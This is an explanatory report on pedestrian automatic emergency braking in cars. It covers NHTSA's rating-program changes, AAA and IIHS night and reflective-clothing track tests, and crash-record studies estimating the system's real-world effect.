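US NCAP is best known for its star ratings for crash protection. For driver assistance features, NHTSA's website instead shows a check mark if the car meets the performance criteria. Pedestrian AEB was slow to join the list:

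| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | NHTSA seeks comments on adding pedestrian AEB and other features |
| November 2021 | A new federal law tells NHTSA to finish that process |
| March 2022 | NHTSA publishes a new proposal |
| December 2024 | NHTSA adopts pedestrian AEB, starting with model year 2026 |
| April 2025 | An automakers' group asks for a delay of at least a year |
| September 2025 | NHTSA postpones the start to model year 2027 |

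NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) added pedestrian AEB, blind spot warning, blind spot intervention and lane keeping assist to the program. The agency designed the new tests to be compatible with its 2024 automatic braking rule so that carmakers could build one system to satisfy both.

The same notice tightened the tests of braking for other vehicles. A car gets one run at each speed, starting with the slowest, and any contact with the vehicle target fails the whole assessment. The tests also include a situation at 80 km/h (50 mph) where braking isn't needed, and the car must not decelerate at 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more. These rules apply to vehicle targets, but the pedestrian assessment is also pass or fail.

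The delay came after the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers and suppliers, complained in a letter that carmakers had less than a year to redesign vehicles, buy equipment and run tests. The letter, described in NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025), also raised unresolved technical questions. NHTSA accepted many of these concerns and said it also needed time to run trial tests of 2025 models, change its website and build new databases. But it disagreed that most cars should be able to pass from the start, since the program is meant to encourage carmakers to exceed the legal minimum.

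Despite the postponement, NHTSA said it would still give pedestrian AEB check marks to 2026 models whose manufacturers had attested that they passed the new tests. A manufacturer can carry that attestation over to 2027 if changes to the car have not affected its performance in the tests.

NHTSA gives separate check marks for pedestrian AEB by day and by night. This makes weak night performance easier to spot than in a combined score, although a buyer cannot tell whether a car barely passed or did much better. The three programs present their results quite differently:

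| Program | Day and night | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP | Separate points, added together | Part of the Crash Avoidance score |
| IIHS | One combined rating | Good, acceptable, marginal or poor |
| US NCAP | Separate results | A check mark for each test passed |

The automakers' group argued that a pass-or-fail result gives carmakers little reason to make gradual improvements. NHTSA agreed that comparative ratings would be useful and plans to introduce them, but it defended using check marks until then. When the agency added forward collision warning to the program in 2011, about 6% of vehicles had a system that met its criteria, and by 2023, 92% did. For automatic braking that responds to other vehicles, the share rose from under 5% in 2017 to over 80% of 2023 models. Check marks may have helped, but these figures can't be used to separate their effect from that of IIHS's ratings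 of the technology or the industry's voluntary commitment to make AEB standard, which coincided with the second increase.

The pedestrian results that NHTSA announced in September 2026 came from a separate set of US NCAP tests, which measure impact protection and do not involve automatic braking. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024), published eight days before the notice on driver assistance, adopted these tests, which use four of Euro NCAP's test devices. The 102 models that passed had hoods, windshield areas and bumpers that met limits on injury risk. On a model's ratings page, NHTSA puts the impact result in a yellow box labeled as pedestrian protection and lists pedestrian AEB with the crash avoidance features, so a car can pass either test without passing the other.

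## How current cars perform on the track

Cars have become much better at stopping for a pedestrian dummy in the dark, but some still drive into it at full speed. In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American drivers' organization AAA, four recent models avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 night runs. When AAA ran the same test in 2019, earlier versions of those models hit the dummy in all 16 runs without giving a warning or braking.

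### AAA's night tests in 2019 and 2025

A driver held each car at 25 mph on a straight, dry track in California, with low beams on and no street lighting. An adult dummy in ordinary clothing crossed the track at 3 mph, and AAA timed the crossing so that the middle of the car's front would hit it. If the car gave a warning, the driver lifted off the accelerator within half a second but did not brake or steer.

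| Model | Collisions avoided in 2019 | Collisions avoided in 2025 | Impact speeds in the other 2025 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | None |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 9 mph |
| Honda Accord (2024) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 11, 25 and 25 mph |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 7, 13, 22 and 24 mph |

In three of the eight collisions, two with the Accord and one with the Malibu, the car neither warned nor braked. In the other five, the car slowed before impact, so the 60% avoidance rate understates the benefit. Averaged over all 20 runs, the braking would cut a 40-year-old's risk of death by about 80%, by Haus's formula. But that risk is only about 6% at 25 mph without braking, and most pedestrians die on faster roads.

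At night, the Accord and Malibu seem to have detected the dummy late. The Accord warned about 1.6 seconds before impact in every daytime run, but only 0.6 to 1.0 seconds before impact in the three night runs in which it responded. The Malibu's warnings came 1.6 to 2.0 seconds before impact by day and 0.8 to 1.3 seconds before at night. The Camry warned about two seconds before impact in both conditions.

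To stop in time, a car traveling at 25 mph must start braking at least 0.57 seconds before it would otherwise hit a pedestrian, even if it immediately brakes at 1 g, about as hard as most cars can manage. In one night run, the Accord began braking with 0.53 seconds left and hit the dummy at 11 mph.

A car can start braking early enough to stop and still hit the dummy. In two night runs, the Malibu began braking 8.8 and 8.9 meters from the dummy. In one it stopped more than a meter short, and in the other it hit the dummy at 22 mph. Its deceleration peaked at 1.03 g in the run where it stopped and 0.69 g in the other. AAA gives no reason for the difference. The software may have briefly lost track of the dummy, or detected it with less confidence, after braking began.

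### Comparing the four cars

The Model 3's results depended partly on the driver. Like many electric cars, it slows when the driver releases the accelerator, because the motor recovers energy from the wheels (regenerative braking). At night, the car warned the driver more than two seconds before impact, and the driver released the accelerator. AAA's distances and times imply that the car had already slowed to 17–20 mph when automatic braking began, less than half a second before impact. If the driver had ignored the warning, the car would still have been going 25 mph, and braking that late could not have stopped it.

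In the Model 3's five daytime runs with the dummy in ordinary clothing, automatic braking never came on. The car hit the dummy at 16 mph in two runs and missed it by 14 to 22 cm in the other three. AAA attributes the misses to regenerative braking, which peaked at 0.2 g. At that rate, a car needs more than 30 meters to stop from 25 mph, and the warnings came 25 to 27 meters from the dummy. The car was probably still moving when it reached the dummy's path, but had slowed enough for the dummy to walk clear first. A car that relies on regenerative braking would do worse with a distracted driver who kept a foot on the accelerator, unless automatic braking came on in that case, which AAA did not test.

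The Camry is probably better than the Malibu at avoiding collisions. If the two cars were equally good and avoided six collisions in their ten combined runs, the Camry would account for five of the six only about 2% of the time. Five runs per car are too few to rank the Accord against the Malibu.

The 60% figure is also a poor estimate for new cars in general. AAA chose the four models because it had tested them in 2019, and all are sedans, so the results don't show how well the systems work in SUVs and pickups, which are now common on American roads. Even for a random sample of 20 runs across all new cars, the confidence interval would be 36% to 81%. The real uncertainty is wider because five runs in one car provide less information about new cars in general than one run in each of five different cars. For these four models, though, the improvement since 2019 is much too large to be due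 to chance.

AAA's cars were also in better condition than many on the road. Dealers aligned the wheels and calibrated the sensors of the three gasoline or hybrid cars before the tests. The Tesla had its wheels aligned, but Tesla told AAA that the car's sensors needed no calibration.

### High-visibility clothing in AAA's tests

AAA repeated the runs with the dummy in a fluorescent shirt and pants with retroreflective bands, which send light back toward its source. Road workers and emergency crews commonly wear this type of outfit, which meets Class 3 of the American standard for high-visibility clothing. The table shows how many collisions each car avoided in five runs.

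| Model | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Total (of 20) | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

In daylight, the clothing did not make the cars worse at avoiding collisions. They avoided 19 of 20, or 95%, according to AAA's fact sheet, *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025). At night, the total barely changed, but results for individual cars did. The Malibu avoided two more collisions than it had without the clothing, while the Accord did worse, hitting the dummy at about 25 mph in every run without warning or braking.

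With so few runs, the Accord's result could be due to chance. The car responded to the dummy in three of its ten night runs, and the dummy wore ordinary clothing in all three. If clothing made no difference, all three responses would fall in the ordinary-clothing runs about one time in twelve. The Malibu's improvement could easily be due to chance too. The Accord's result is more believable because IIHS had already found the same problem in another Honda.

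### IIHS's experiments with reflective clothing and road lighting

IIHS tested three small SUVs from model year 2023 at night: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester (Kidd and Spivey, 2025, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*). Each car approached a crosswalk at 25 mph while an adult dummy crossed from the near or far side. The tests were planned so that the dummy would be a quarter of the way across the car's front if the car hit it.

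The dummy wore one of four outfits: black clothes, white clothes, black clothes under a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with 3 cm wide reflective strips on the limbs and major joints. The researchers also set the road lighting to 0, 10 or 20 lux, measured 1.5 meters above the crosswalk. The Federal Highway Administration recommends 20 lux for crosswalks. They tested every combination with low beams and added runs with high beams for the dummy in black. They ran each setup up to three times, or fewer if the first trials gave a consistent result.

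The cars hit the dummy in 59% of the 167 trials. The Mazda hit it in 88% of its trials, the Honda in 84% and the Subaru in 2%. The next table shows the average reduction in speed before impact, where 100% means the car avoided the dummy.

| Clothing and lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no road lighting, low beams | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, no road lighting, high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
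| Black, 10 lux, low beams | Some reduction | 31% | 100% |
| Black, 20 lux, low beams | Some reduction | 84% | 100% |
| White, 10 or 20 lux, low beams | More than 40% | About 34% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, 0, 10 and 20 lux, low beams | 0% | 53%, 58% and 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips, any road lighting, low beams | 0% | 0% | 100% in all trials but one |

For the dummy in black, switching from low to high beams lowered the Mazda's average impact speed from about 17 mph to 8 mph. This is consistent with an earlier IIHS study, cited by Kidd and Spivey, in which high beams brought night performance close to daytime levels. Road lighting helped less consistently. For the Mazda, 10 lux made almost no difference and 20 lux made a large one, but only when the dummy wore black. More road lighting never clearly worsened a car's performance.

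The Honda and Mazda systems both failed when the dummy wore reflective strips. Such strips help human drivers, who can recognize a walking person from a few bright points moving at the wrists, knees and ankles, which is why researchers place the strips on the joints. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the strips broke up the dummy's outline, so the software registered several separate bright shapes instead of one human body. Few training images are likely to show someone in black with glowing bands on their arms and legs.

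The Mazda's other results fit this explanation. It slowed more for the dummy in the jacket, which forms one large bright shape, than for the dummy in plain black on an unlit road. The Honda, however, did not respond to the jacket or the strips. Perhaps its software also could not recognize a bright torso without visible legs as a person, or perhaps the reflection was so strong that the camera recorded a white patch with no detail. Kidd and Spivey had no access to the software, so any explanation is a guess.

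Adding radar doesn't necessarily solve the problem. All three systems used cameras and two also used radar, so at least one of the two cars that failed had radar. Its radar may have received an echo from the dummy, but that would not trigger the brakes if the software requires the camera to confirm that an object is a person.

Kidd and Spivey ran no statistical tests because they had only three cars, which behaved very differently. Still, the total lack of response to the strips, in both crossing directions and at all three light levels, is hard to attribute to chance. They also noted that road workers' reflective bands sit on bright fluorescent cloth rather than black, which might keep the outline of the body visible. AAA's later tests used that kind of clothing, and the Accord still failed to respond at night. The Camry and Model 3 had no trouble with it, and the Subaru had little difficulty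 with either the jacket or the strips, so the weakness is limited to particular systems and carmakers can evidently avoid it.

Both groups of researchers want rating programs to vary the dummy's clothing. The standard dummies must look like a person to cameras and radar, but if every program uses similar ones, carmakers can score well by tuning their software to that one appearance.

### IIHS and Euro NCAP ratings

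In IIHS's first night ratings, in 2022, a good daytime rating was a poor predictor of performance in the dark. Twelve vehicles earned only a basic rating or no credit at night, and eight of them had a superior or advanced rating by day.

Many recent results are good under the tougher test that replaced those ratings in 2024. Mazda's redesigned 2026 CX-5 earned a good pedestrian rating, according to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards*. That looks like a large improvement on the 2023 model in Kidd and Spivey's experiment, although the rating does not measure how the new car responds to reflective strips. IIHS (2026) announced in May that the 2026 Hyundai Palisade and Toyota Prius also qualified for Top Safety Pick+, which requires a good pedestrian rating.

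The Honda Ridgeline pickup, one of 16 newly rated vehicles, earned poor ratings in both of IIHS's crash-prevention tests, which cover braking for vehicles and braking for pedestrians, according to the Miami Herald.

A car can also earn a good rating without avoiding the dummy in every test. Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybertruck, Volkswagen ID Buzz, Ford F-150 Lightning, And More New EVs* reports IIHS results for electric vehicles. The Cybertruck, Tesla Model 3, Ford F-150 Lightning and Nissan Ariya all earned good ratings, but only the two Teslas avoided the dummy in every test. The F-150 Lightning and Ariya avoided it in most tests and slowed considerably in the rest. The Volkswagen ID Buzz and Chevrolet Blazer EV were rated acceptable, one step below good.

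The Model 3 had a perfect record in IIHS's tests, but in AAA's tests a Model 3 hit the ordinarily dressed dummy in three of ten runs by day and night. The cars may have had different software, since Tesla updates its cars remotely. In AAA's procedure, the driver released the accelerator, which may also have affected when, or whether, automatic braking came on. One set of track results does not fully predict another, even for the same model at similar speeds.

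These examples show that many cars now do well in the dark, but they give only a rough idea of how the whole market has changed. The 2022 and current ratings are not directly comparable, and lists of award winners leave out cars with low pedestrian ratings. IIHS reported that in one batch of nine new winners, most had good pedestrian ratings and the Hyundai Santa Cruz had an acceptable one.

Tests of braking for other vehicles are separate from pedestrian tests, though their results are easy to confuse. IIHS reports that more than 77% of the 2026 models it had tested by March 2026 earned an acceptable or good rating in its new vehicle-to-vehicle test, up from just over 70% of 2025 models. That test uses a car, a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets and runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph, while IIHS's tests with a crossing pedestrian go no faster than 25 mph.

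Euro NCAP's overall scores are even harder to use for this purpose, because pedestrian scenarios contribute only a small part of them. A fair comparison over time would need to use the separate pedestrian points and stop at the end of 2025, before the protocol changed.

### NHTSA's tests of model year 2025 cars

NHTSA has also tested 2025 models to prepare for adding pedestrian AEB to US NCAP. Preliminary results show that current systems have trouble "consistently avoiding contact" at high speed and in low light, according to the agency's November 24, 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected." The agency cites these results as a reason to delay its automatic braking rule.

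The press release gives no figures for how many cars NHTSA tested, how often they hit the target or how fast they were going when they did. The statement also covers AEB in general, so "high-speed" could refer mainly to braking for vehicles, which NHTSA tests at higher speeds than braking for pedestrians. The trouble in low light probably does concern pedestrians.

AAA's night results are consistent with that part of NHTSA's statement. If a car had to avoid contact in all five runs to pass, only the Camry would have passed AAA's night test, at 25 mph. But "inconsistent" can describe very different cars. A car that touches the dummy at 3 mph in a single run fails a no-contact test, as does a car that never brakes, even though nearly everyone hit at 3 mph would survive. NHTSA would need to publish impact speeds to show how far current cars are from meeting its standard and how much protection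 they already provide.

### What a track result can establish

A failure on the track is usually more informative than a success. AAA's dummy moved at a steady walking pace for about two seconds before the planned impact, on a dry, open track with no other traffic. A car that doesn't respond under those conditions will probably also fail to respond to many real pedestrians on dark roads, who may be partly hidden, farther away or moving less predictably.

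Avoiding the dummy in every one of a few runs is weak evidence that a car will stop reliably. A car that fails to stop one time in four would still have about a 24% chance of avoiding the dummy in all of five runs, and about a 42% chance in all of three. Test programs reduce this problem by using several speeds and scenarios, but they would need many more runs to distinguish a car that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 10% of the time.

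Success at 25 mph is also weak evidence of how a car will perform at 45 mph. At night the Camry began braking about 1.2 seconds before impact. If a car traveling at 45 mph began braking with the same time left, and its brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond and then slowed it at 8 m/s², it would still hit the person at about 24 mph. The Camry may start braking earlier at higher speeds, but AAA tested only one speed.

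AAA's crossing tests, like those of the rating programs, had no runs in which the dummy stopped before reaching the car's path, so unnecessary braking did not count against a car.

Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, argues that carmakers do well on the tests they know about, but "you go outside of those standards, and the performance is less effective," as he said in Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night*. The clothing experiments support him, since some systems stopped responding when the dummy's outfit changed. But at 25 mph, the Accord and Malibu also struggled with an ordinary dummy crossing in the dark, a test much like one IIHS already runs.

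## What crash records show about collisions with pedestrians

Cars with pedestrian AEB hit fewer people than similar cars without it, but the difference is smaller than track results might suggest. Most estimates from crash records put the reduction between 9% and 27%. The evidence for a benefit in daylight is fairly strong, but findings on its effect in the dark conflict.

To compare the collisions of equipped and unequipped cars, researchers need a measure of exposure, meaning how much each group is on the road, because one group may contain more cars or cover more miles. Some use the time the cars were insured, and others use the number of crashes of a type that the system cannot affect.

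### Crashes per insured vehicle year

The best-known American study, Cicchino's *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), used insured vehicle years as a measure. One insured vehicle year is one car insured for a year, or two cars insured for six months each. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an IIHS affiliate that analyzes insurance data, supplied the insurance records. Cicchino's full report accompanied IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022).

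Cicchino chose models from 2017 to 2020 on which pedestrian AEB was optional, so she could compare the same model with and without it. Police in 18 states reported 1,483 crashes in which these cars hit pedestrians, not counting crashes in which the car was backing up. The table shows the raw rates for the three makes with the most crashes.

| Make | Crashes per 100,000 insured vehicle years, equipped | Unequipped | Difference |
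|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | 27.1 | 47.0 | 42% lower |
| Nissan | 54.5 | 61.5 | 11% lower |
| Subaru | 17.9 | 25.2 | 29% lower |
| All 12 makes | 24.0 | 41.6 | 42% lower |

The overall difference of 42% overstates the system's effect, because Nissans and Kias made up a large part of the unequipped group but a small part of the equipped one. Even equipped Nissans hit pedestrians more often than unequipped Hondas, probably because of who drove them and where. Cicchino therefore adjusted for the model and model year, the visibility its headlights provide, the state, the calendar year, and the driver's age and gender. The adjusted reduction was 27%, with a confidence interval of 14% to 38%. For crashes that injured a pedestrian, it was 30% (17% to 40%).

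These adjustments can't remove every difference. Carmakers often reserve optional equipment for more expensive versions of a model, and buyers of those versions may drive different amounts or in different places. Insurance records usually describe a car's main driver, who may not have been driving when it crashed. They also don't include how much a car is driven at night or on fast roads.

### Quasi-induced exposure

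Quasi-induced exposure replaces insured time with a count of control crashes, which the system should not affect. Researchers usually use crashes in which the car was struck from behind. A car that spends twice as much time in traffic is roughly twice as likely to be struck from behind, whether or not it can detect pedestrians. Researchers compare the number of pedestrian collisions per control crash in equipped and unequipped cars.

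Amin and colleagues did this with Swedish crashes from 2012 to 2022, using cars from the same model years:

| Cars | Hit a pedestrian | Struck from behind | Pedestrian collisions per control crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipped | 438 | 1,361 | 0.322 |
| Unequipped | 1,690 | 4,206 | 0.402 |

The result is the first ratio divided by the second:

(438 ÷ 1,361) ÷ (1,690 ÷ 4,206) = 0.80

The equipped cars hit 438 people, 20% fewer than the roughly 547 they would have hit if they had hit pedestrians at the unequipped cars' rate.

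The margin of error depends on the same four counts:

1.96 × 0.80 × √(1/438 + 1/1,361 + 1/1,690 + 1/4,206) = 0.10

The confidence interval is therefore about 10% to 30%. The smallest count, 438, contributes most of the uncertainty, so adding thousands more unequipped cars would barely narrow the interval.

Most researchers use logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the same kind of ratio while adjusting for differences between the groups. Cicchino also ran this analysis in states whose records included the speed limit, light conditions and whether the car was turning. With 646 pedestrian crashes and 32,050 control crashes, she found a 25% reduction (5% to 41%), close to her other estimate of 27%. The agreement is reassuring because the two measures of exposure have different weaknesses, but the check is not fully independent because both analyses use many of the same crashes.

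### How control crashes can mislead

Control crashes tend to happen on faster roads than pedestrian collisions. Where the Swedish records gave a speed limit, 91% of pedestrian collisions were on roads with limits of 50 km/h (31 mph) or less, but 63% of control crashes were on faster roads. If equipped cars do more highway driving than other cars, they will be struck from behind fairly often while passing few pedestrians, so the system will seem to prevent pedestrian collisions even if it does nothing.

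Amin and colleagues did not adjust their overall result for the driver, the model year or anything else. But when they analyzed slow and fast roads separately, they found a 20% reduction on each. Highway driving therefore probably doesn't explain their result, though differences in the age of the cars or drivers could still explain it.

Pedestrian AEB could also affect the control crashes, since a car that brakes suddenly may be struck from behind. Kullgren, Amin and Tingvall (2023) saw no reason to expect this in their earlier analysis of Swedish crashes, *Effects on crash risk of automatic emergency braking systems for pedestrians*. If pedestrian AEB made equipped cars 5% more likely to be struck from behind, the true Swedish reduction would be 16% instead of 20%. The real increase is probably smaller, because false activations seem to cause only a tiny share of rear-end crashes.

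Police never hear about many minor collisions. This doesn't bias the results if the same share of collisions goes unreported for equipped and unequipped cars. But automatic braking may slow a car enough that the pedestrian gets a bruise instead of a broken leg, and if nobody then calls the police, researchers will count the collision as prevented.

Some errors make the system seem less effective than it is. If it prevents 25% of collisions when switched on, but one in five owners has switched it off, the measured reduction will be only 20%. Mistakes about which cars have the system also lower the measured reduction. Kullgren and colleagues therefore argue that the true benefit may be larger than they measured. That is reasonable for random errors, but systematic differences between drivers or cars can make the estimate too high or too low.

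### Newer cars and the PARTS estimate

The largest study is PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025). Nine automakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles across 168 models. MITRE matched these records to police reports from 16 states and used quasi-induced exposure to estimate the system's effect.

Equipped vehicles had 9% fewer frontal crashes with "non-motorists," with an interval of 3% to 14%. Non-motorists include cyclists, scooter riders and wheelchair users as well as people on foot. The analysis covers only single-vehicle crashes with at least a possible injury, because police records miss many collisions without injuries.

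| Vehicles | Frontal crashes with non-motorists | Struck from behind |
|---|---|---|
| Equipped | 4,168 | 290,485 |
| Unequipped | 12,883 | 660,072 |

The calculation used for Sweden would give a 26% reduction in the PARTS data. PARTS removed about two-thirds of this apparent benefit by adjusting for the driver's age and gender, alcohol or drugs, distraction, weather, light, speed limit, vehicle type, model year and several other factors.

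Model year is particularly difficult to control for. Newer cars tend to crash less for many reasons, and nearly all new cars now have pedestrian AEB, which leaves few without it for comparison. It is therefore easy to mistake the effect of other improvements for the effect of AEB.

To deal with this, PARTS estimated how crash risk changed from one model year to the next between 2015 and 2019. It then assumed that the same trend continued through 2023 and subtracted it from the apparent benefit of the system in newer vehicles. PARTS acknowledges that this assumption may be wrong. If the trend slowed after 2019, PARTS subtracted too much and the true benefit is larger than 9%, but if the trend accelerated, the benefit is smaller.

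The Swedish estimate of 20% had no such correction. A correction might shrink it too, though not necessarily by as much, because the two countries differ in their cars, drivers and roads.

*Analysis of real word safety benefits of pedestrian autonomous emergency braking (PAEB)* (Keall and Newstead, 2026), a study from Australia and New Zealand, analyzed injury crashes from 2016 to 2023. Cars with pedestrian AEB had 17% fewer collisions with pedestrians or cyclists (5% to 27%) than cars with no automatic braking. Cars whose AEB could not detect pedestrians showed no reduction, though they were probably newer, on average, than the cars with no automatic braking. If newer cars simply hit fewer people, these cars should have shown some reduction too. Kullgren and colleagues made a similar rough comparison for low-speed AEB designed to prevent collisions with other vehicles and found no sign that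 it reduced pedestrian collisions.

### Why the estimates run from 9% to 27%

The table compares the main results. It also includes a recent University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) estimate for General Motors vehicles, which is above the usual range.

| Study | Country | Collisions counted | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchino, insured vehicle years | United States | Pedestrians | 27% | 14% to 38% |
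| Cicchino, control crashes | United States | Pedestrians | 25% | 5% to 41% |
| Kullgren and colleagues | Sweden | Pedestrians | 8% | 23% fewer to 7% more |
| Amin and colleagues | Sweden | Pedestrians | 20% | 10% to 30% |
| PARTS | United States | Pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists, frontal injury crashes | 9% | 3% to 14% |
| Keall and Newstead | Australia and New Zealand | Pedestrians and cyclists, injury crashes | 17% | 5% to 27% |
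| UMTRI | United States | Pedestrians, frontal injury crashes | 35% | Not given |

Chance explains some of the spread, since most of the intervals overlap. The two Swedish results are easily compatible, and the later study probably includes most of the crashes in the earlier one. But if the true effect were the same in both American studies, chance would produce a gap as wide as 9% to 27% only about 1% of the time. The gap is even wider if both figures cover only injury crashes.

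Counting cyclists may lower the PARTS estimate. In a paper on bicycle crashes, Cicchino wrote that AEB systems will need to detect cyclists crossing the car's path to reduce these crashes meaningfully. If 40% of the people in the PARTS crashes were cyclists and the system did nothing for them, the reduction for everyone else would be 15%. For that reduction to reach 27%, two-thirds of the people would have to be cyclists, so counting them can't explain the whole gap. It may not explain any of it, because Amin and colleagues found that cars able to detect cyclists hit 20% fewer of them, and Keall and Newstead found no evidence that cyclists benefited less than pedestrians.

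The two American studies also covered different vehicles. Hondas, Nissans and Subarus accounted for 88% of the crashes in Cicchino's study, so her result mostly describes those makes. PARTS had no data from Nissan but included many other makes, as well as full-size pickups. Ordinary AEB prevented a smaller share of rear-end crashes in those pickups than in other vehicles. PARTS did not find that the effectiveness of pedestrian AEB varied by vehicle type, although its test could have missed a real difference.

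Results also vary among studies of single automakers. IIHS and HLDI cite a 2021 study of GM vehicles that found a 14% reduction and one of Toyotas that found 16%, neither statistically significant. A Swedish study of Volvos found a 21% reduction, but with few crashes and a wide interval. *Effect of Subaru EyeSight on pedestrian-related bodily injury liability claim frequencies* (Wakeman, Moore and colleagues, 2019) reported the largest early reduction, using American insurance data. It counted injury claims with no accompanying claim for vehicle damage, which often mean that a car hit a pedestrian. Subarus with the company's EyeSight system had 35% fewer of these claims, a statistically significant difference. The records didn't include where the crash happened, only where the owner lived.

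Cicchino compared versions of the same model, which removes most differences in design and is an advantage over PARTS. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pedestrian AEB from the effects of other options sold with it. More than 70% of the equipped cars in the crashes she studied had high-beam assist, while most of the unequipped cars did not. The 2021 GM study linked high-beam assist to 26% fewer nighttime crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and animals. High-beam assist may therefore have inflated Cicchino's estimate for crashes in the dark, but it cannot explain the 32% reduction she found in daylight.

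The new 35% estimate covers GM vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024. GM (2026) announced the results in May and described the reductions as statistically significant. GM supplied equipment records for about 12 million vehicles. UMTRI matched them to more than 700,000 police-reported crashes in 18 states and estimated the effects independently.

The 35% figure is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about new cars in general. GM's newer systems may be better than those in the earlier studies. However, they come from model years in which PARTS found few unequipped vehicles left to compare. UMTRI adjusted for model year, which may not be enough when nearly all the newest cars have the system. PARTS compared its 2015–2019 vehicles with its 2020–2023 vehicles and found no statistically clear change in the effect of pedestrian AEB.

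Some widely reported insurance figures cover property damage, not injuries to pedestrians. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) describes an HLDI study in which cars with basic AEB had 13% fewer property damage claims. Cars with a larger package that included pedestrian detection had up to 39% fewer, but that figure reflects the combined effect of several features.

### Speed limits, turning cars and weather

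Cicchino used control crashes to estimate the effect in different situations:

| Situation | Change in pedestrian crashes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% fewer | 55% fewer to 2% more |
| Speed limit of 30–35 mph | 34% fewer | 54% fewer to 5% fewer |
| Speed limit of 40–45 mph | 22% fewer | 45% fewer to 19% more |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | 32% more | 30% fewer to 150% more |
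| Car not turning | 34% fewer | 49% fewer to 13% fewer |
| Car turning | 10% more | 29% fewer to 68% more |

She found no evidence of a benefit on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, but her data included only about 50 crashes on such roads, so the confidence interval includes both a substantial benefit and a large increase in crash risk. The difference in effect between these roads and slower ones was not statistically significant.

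The result for turning cars is more certain. They accounted for 30% of the crashes, or about 190, and the system was significantly less effective for them than for other cars. This reduces its overall effect on collisions more than its effect on deaths, because pedestrians hit by turning cars rarely die.

When Cicchino left out crashes that involved turning cars, unlit roads at night or speed limits of 50 mph or more, the reduction rose to 49% when measured against insured vehicle years (32% to 62%) and 45% when measured against control crashes (24% to 60%).

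Cicchino had reason from earlier track tests to expect the systems to work poorly in these conditions, but leaving out the groups with the worst results still tends to overstate how well the systems work in the rest.

The Swedish results from Amin and colleagues look different at first:

| Situation | Change in pedestrian collisions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit of 10–50 km/h (6–31 mph) | 20% fewer | 33% fewer to 7% fewer |
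| Speed limit of 60–120 km/h (37–75 mph) | 20% fewer | 49% fewer to 9% more |
| Good visibility | 17% fewer | 29% fewer to 6% fewer |
| Rain, fog or snow | 34% fewer | 55% fewer to 13% fewer |
| Intersections | 34% fewer | 49% fewer to 18% fewer |
| Straight roads | 11% fewer | 25% fewer to 2% more |

The Swedish study's faster-road group starts at 37 mph, so it includes roads like those in Cicchino's 40–45 mph group, where she found a 22% reduction. It also contains only 39 collisions with equipped cars. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither measures the effect on fast roads precisely.

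The large reduction at Swedish intersections doesn't contradict Cicchino's result for turning cars, because many cars go straight through an intersection. Amin and colleagues did not analyze turning cars separately.

The system did better in rain, fog and snow, even though they make detection harder. The difference could easily be due to chance. Kullgren and colleagues, who saw a similar pattern, suggest that bad weather may impair the driver more than the car. In that case, the system could detect fewer people in the rain and still prevent a larger share of collisions, because these percentages measure what it adds to a human driver, not how well it detects people.

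PARTS found no evidence that the effect varied with weather, speed limit or location at an intersection. It used a strict test that reduces false findings but can miss real differences.

### Does pedestrian AEB work in the dark?

Three of the studies published separate estimates for daylight and darkness:

| Study and light | Change in pedestrian collisions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
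| Cicchino, daylight | 32% fewer | 49% fewer to 9% fewer |
| Cicchino, dark with street lighting, dawn or dusk | 33% fewer | 56% fewer to 1% more |
| Cicchino, dark without street lighting | 32% more | 25% fewer to 133% more |
| Kullgren and colleagues, daylight or twilight | 18% fewer | 37% fewer to 1% more |
| Kullgren and colleagues, dark | 8% more | 45% more to 29% fewer |
| Amin and colleagues, daylight | 20% fewer | 32% fewer to 8% fewer |
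| Amin and colleagues, dark | 17% fewer | 35% fewer to 1% more |

Keall and Newstead went further and estimated a larger benefit at night than by day. PARTS found no evidence of a difference.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the studies define darkness. Cicchino separated lit roads from unlit ones, while the Swedish researchers grouped them together. Most Swedish pedestrian collisions happened on roads with low speed limits, which are often in towns and probably have streetlights. Combining Cicchino's two groups, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives a reduction of about 15% in the dark, close to the 17% that Amin and colleagues found.

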